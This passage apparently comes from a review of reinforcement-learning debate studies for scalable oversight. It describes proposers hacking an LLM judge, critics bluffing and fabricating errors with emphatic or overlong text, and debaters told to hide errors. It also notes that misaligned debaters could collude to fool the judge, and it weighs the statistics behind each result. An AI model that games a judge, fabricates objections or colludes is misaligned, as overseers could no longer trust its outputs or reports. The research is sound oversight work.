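The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal, which brought the proposer close to the accuracy it had reached in two-turn debate with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had made no difference.

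Most of the critic's objections were bluffs, and the valid ones were nearly always about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed in two-turn debates but seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, even though the proposer's rebuttals were no calmer than the critiques. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that extra turns help, but admit that neither side learned to argue as they had hoped.

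The paper illustrates the benefit of a rebuttal with a sample in which the proposer defeats a vague bluff. The solution is correct, but the critic asks the judge to look carefully at one derivative. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard, and the judge accepts the answer. However, the second critic prompt tells a critic that cannot find an error to direct the judge's attention to some part of the solution. If this critic had that prompt, it was following instructions, and the example is weak evidence of what it learned in training.

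After comparing the judges, the researchers suggested that how fast a judge deteriorates matters more than how good it is at the start. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started lower than the standard judge without one, but the two declined at about the same rate. A judge with a low but steady correlation keeps giving the proposer a weak signal in the right direction, while a judge that starts out better but declines quickly will eventually reward the wrong things.

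### Debaters told to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt instructed the proposer to hide a subtle error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the proposer followed this instruction, sometimes clumsily. One output included a remark that the proposer was supposed to give a wrong answer.

In one early sample, the problem asks for the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are different. The correct answer is 4,096. The proposer shows that each case it has tried is impossible, but still answers 1,024. The standard judge rejects this only after a very long evaluation. Partway through, it states that 1,024 is the known answer to this competition problem. It corrects itself after recalculating the eighth root and finding that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. A judge limited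 to 50 words would not have had room for this correction.

During training, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because this was an easier way to win than constructing a convincing falsehood. Peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs under each protocol.

The critic was instructed to push the judge towards the wrong verdict in every case, by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. With the weakened judge, it kept fabricating errors throughout training, as expected, since it was rewarded as much for defeating a correct answer as a wrong one. The judge performed worse as a result, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

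Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model prompted to mislead may have no lasting tendency to do so, and they left tests of learned misbehaviour for later. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that do not collude and relying on the opposed rewards to prevent collusion from developing.

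### Why critiques needed a word limit

All the main runs limited how much the critic could write, because the proposer's accuracy had collapsed in early runs where the critic won almost every debate with ever-longer critiques. These critiques exploited the judge's bias towards length.

A critic that wins too often also leaves the proposer with nothing to learn from. Suppose each answer has only a 2% chance of acceptance and the algorithm compares eight answers to the same question. In 85% of such groups, the judge rejects all eight, every answer earns the same reward, and the proposer's update is zero. (Averaging several verdicts on each answer helps, because some answers may still win one or two.)

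The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and all three gave similar training curves. The proposer's first solution had no such limit, and the critic could reason privately for as long as it wanted.

With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues describe critics that demanded rejection because of a supposedly catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. A word limit blocks only one exploitable style. They conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge by default unless something restricts them.

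A critic limited to 100 words can point to an error but may not be able to prove that it is one. In the debate about the minimum, the critic only asserted that the cubic had one real root, and the judge verified this itself. If the judge had been unable to do so, it would have had to accept the claim without proof or ignore a correct objection. Subtle flaws take the longest to explain, and they are also the ones a weak judge most needs help with.

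The limit would also be harder to choose on a task without known answers. A developer could still see that the critic was winning nearly every time, but could not easily tell a critic that won slightly too often from one that was finding real mistakes.

### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to fix proposer-only training without adding an opponent. In one version, the judge saw two solutions to the same question and chose the better one. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than before, although they had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. One likely reason is that the judge must choose even when both solutions are right or both are wrong, and in those cases it can't choose by correctness.

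In the other version, the proposer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from solving the problem.

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debate with a static critic or a rule allowing draws did no better than proposer-only training, and sometimes did worse. The team concludes that the critic must train alongside the proposer. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N result, but it fits that group's suggestion that a stronger critic may matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit a static one. The DeepMind team reports the static-critic result in a single sentence without figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the main comparison.

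Another experiment examined what limits the critic by keeping the proposer fixed and training the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones better than it could persuade the judge of the difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may tend to stick to its first opinion.

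### Persuasion generalises more easily than mathematics

A proposer trained on only a fifth of the training questions earned reward faster on those questions but was less accurate on new ones. This happened whether the reward came from the judge or from the true answers. However, the gap between reward on training questions and reward on new ones was much smaller with the judge's verdicts than with the true answers, where it was large.

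The researchers infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because the judge's errors recur from question to question more than mathematical methods do. A model might therefore learn a habit from even a few questions on which the judge can be fooled, then apply it to all the others.

Developers usually detect overfitting by checking whether performance drops on questions the model has not seen. This check fails if exploiting the judge works equally well on new questions, because the reward on them stays high while accuracy falls.

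### How far the headline result can be trusted

The finding that debate reduces reward hacking combines two claims: accuracy peaked higher, and it did not fall afterwards. Each has a different weakness.

The evidence for the higher peak is a small difference and a lenient statistical comparison. Kenton and colleagues pooled three proposer-only runs, which differed only in their random seeds, and compared them with four pooled debate runs. The debate runs used three different word limits and, in one case, a different critic prompt. They checked that these runs behaved similarly before combining them. Only one run used the true answers, so the 45% figure depends on three uncertain numbers. If debate's advantage over proposer-only training were one point smaller, the figure would be 24%.

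Their analysis gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, or a difference of about three standard errors. As they acknowledge, this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent when they mostly succeed or fail together. If this correlation cut the effective sample size to a quarter, the difference would be only 1.5 standard errors and the probability about 93%. The analysis also ignores differences between whole training runs, of which there were few.

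The results may also be slightly biased in debate's favour. The researchers used the same validation data to find each run's best period and to measure performance in that period, so the peaks include some luck. A run that stays near its maximum for a long time has more chances to get a lucky score than a run that peaks and declines.

A more serious problem with the claim about stability is that the proposer probably changed more slowly in debate. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the proposer-only learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. As a crude estimate, the part of the model that writes solutions changed an eighth as much per step. Impersonation reached 90% of outputs 30% of the way through proposer-only training. If the habit depended only on the total amount of change, reaching the same level in debate would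 take 2.4 times as many steps as the entire proposer-only run.

The obvious control is to train the proposer alone at the lower rate, preferably with half the batch, but Kenton and colleagues report no such run. Their results show that exploitation can be delayed even without a critic. With the weakened judge, a proposer trained alone and instructed to give wrong answers took longer to start exploiting the judge, because it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction.

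Slower updates cannot easily explain the whole result. They should slow the learning of both mathematics and tricks, so accuracy would reach the same peak later and then decline. In debate, accuracy instead levelled off about 40% of the way through training, slightly above the proposer-only peak. That suggests the critic changed what the proposer learned as well as how fast. But a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a model's peak by itself, and the argument relies on the two-point difference, which has weak statistical support.

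A similar objection applies to the advantage of the rebuttal. With three turns to train instead of two, only a third of the batch goes to the proposer's solutions, so they change even more slowly. The difference in styles is harder to attribute to training speed, because by the late stages of debate training the proposer had learned a good deal of mathematics and still did not impersonate the judge.

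### Why the two studies disagree about the judge

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. In their view, the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its questions and judge most of the answers, so they had to handicap it by limiting each piece of writing, including private reasoning, to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The proposer and critic therefore had little to learn except persuasion. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all of the models' weights.

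This account fits the runs in which Qwen judged its own debates, where verdicts were nearly perfect at the start. It fits the Llama runs less well, because the Llama judge was far from perfect and its accuracy fell the most.

Differences in the judges and in the length of the critiques probably matter as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, well above the 150 that Kenton and colleagues permitted. When they set no length limit, their critics dominated the game. Their standard judge also reasoned at length and was warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. When they weakened this judge, the critic resorted to fabrication and capital letters, much as Wells and colleagues saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which involved no training, found that critics helped only where the judge checked their claims instead of repeating them.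 The standard Gemini judge checked the critic's claims, while the Llama judge was apparently swayed by strong language.

The studies also differed in who spoke last. In the four-turn debates that Wells and colleagues ran, the critic had two turns, including the final one, which made the back-stab possible. In DeepMind's three-turn debates, the proposer spoke last.

No one appears to have replicated either study as of early October 2026. Guan and Hou also used reinforcement learning to train debaters in unequal roles, but their prover–estimator protocol has different rules and rewards, and their debaters learned too little to show whether a critic restrains a proposer.
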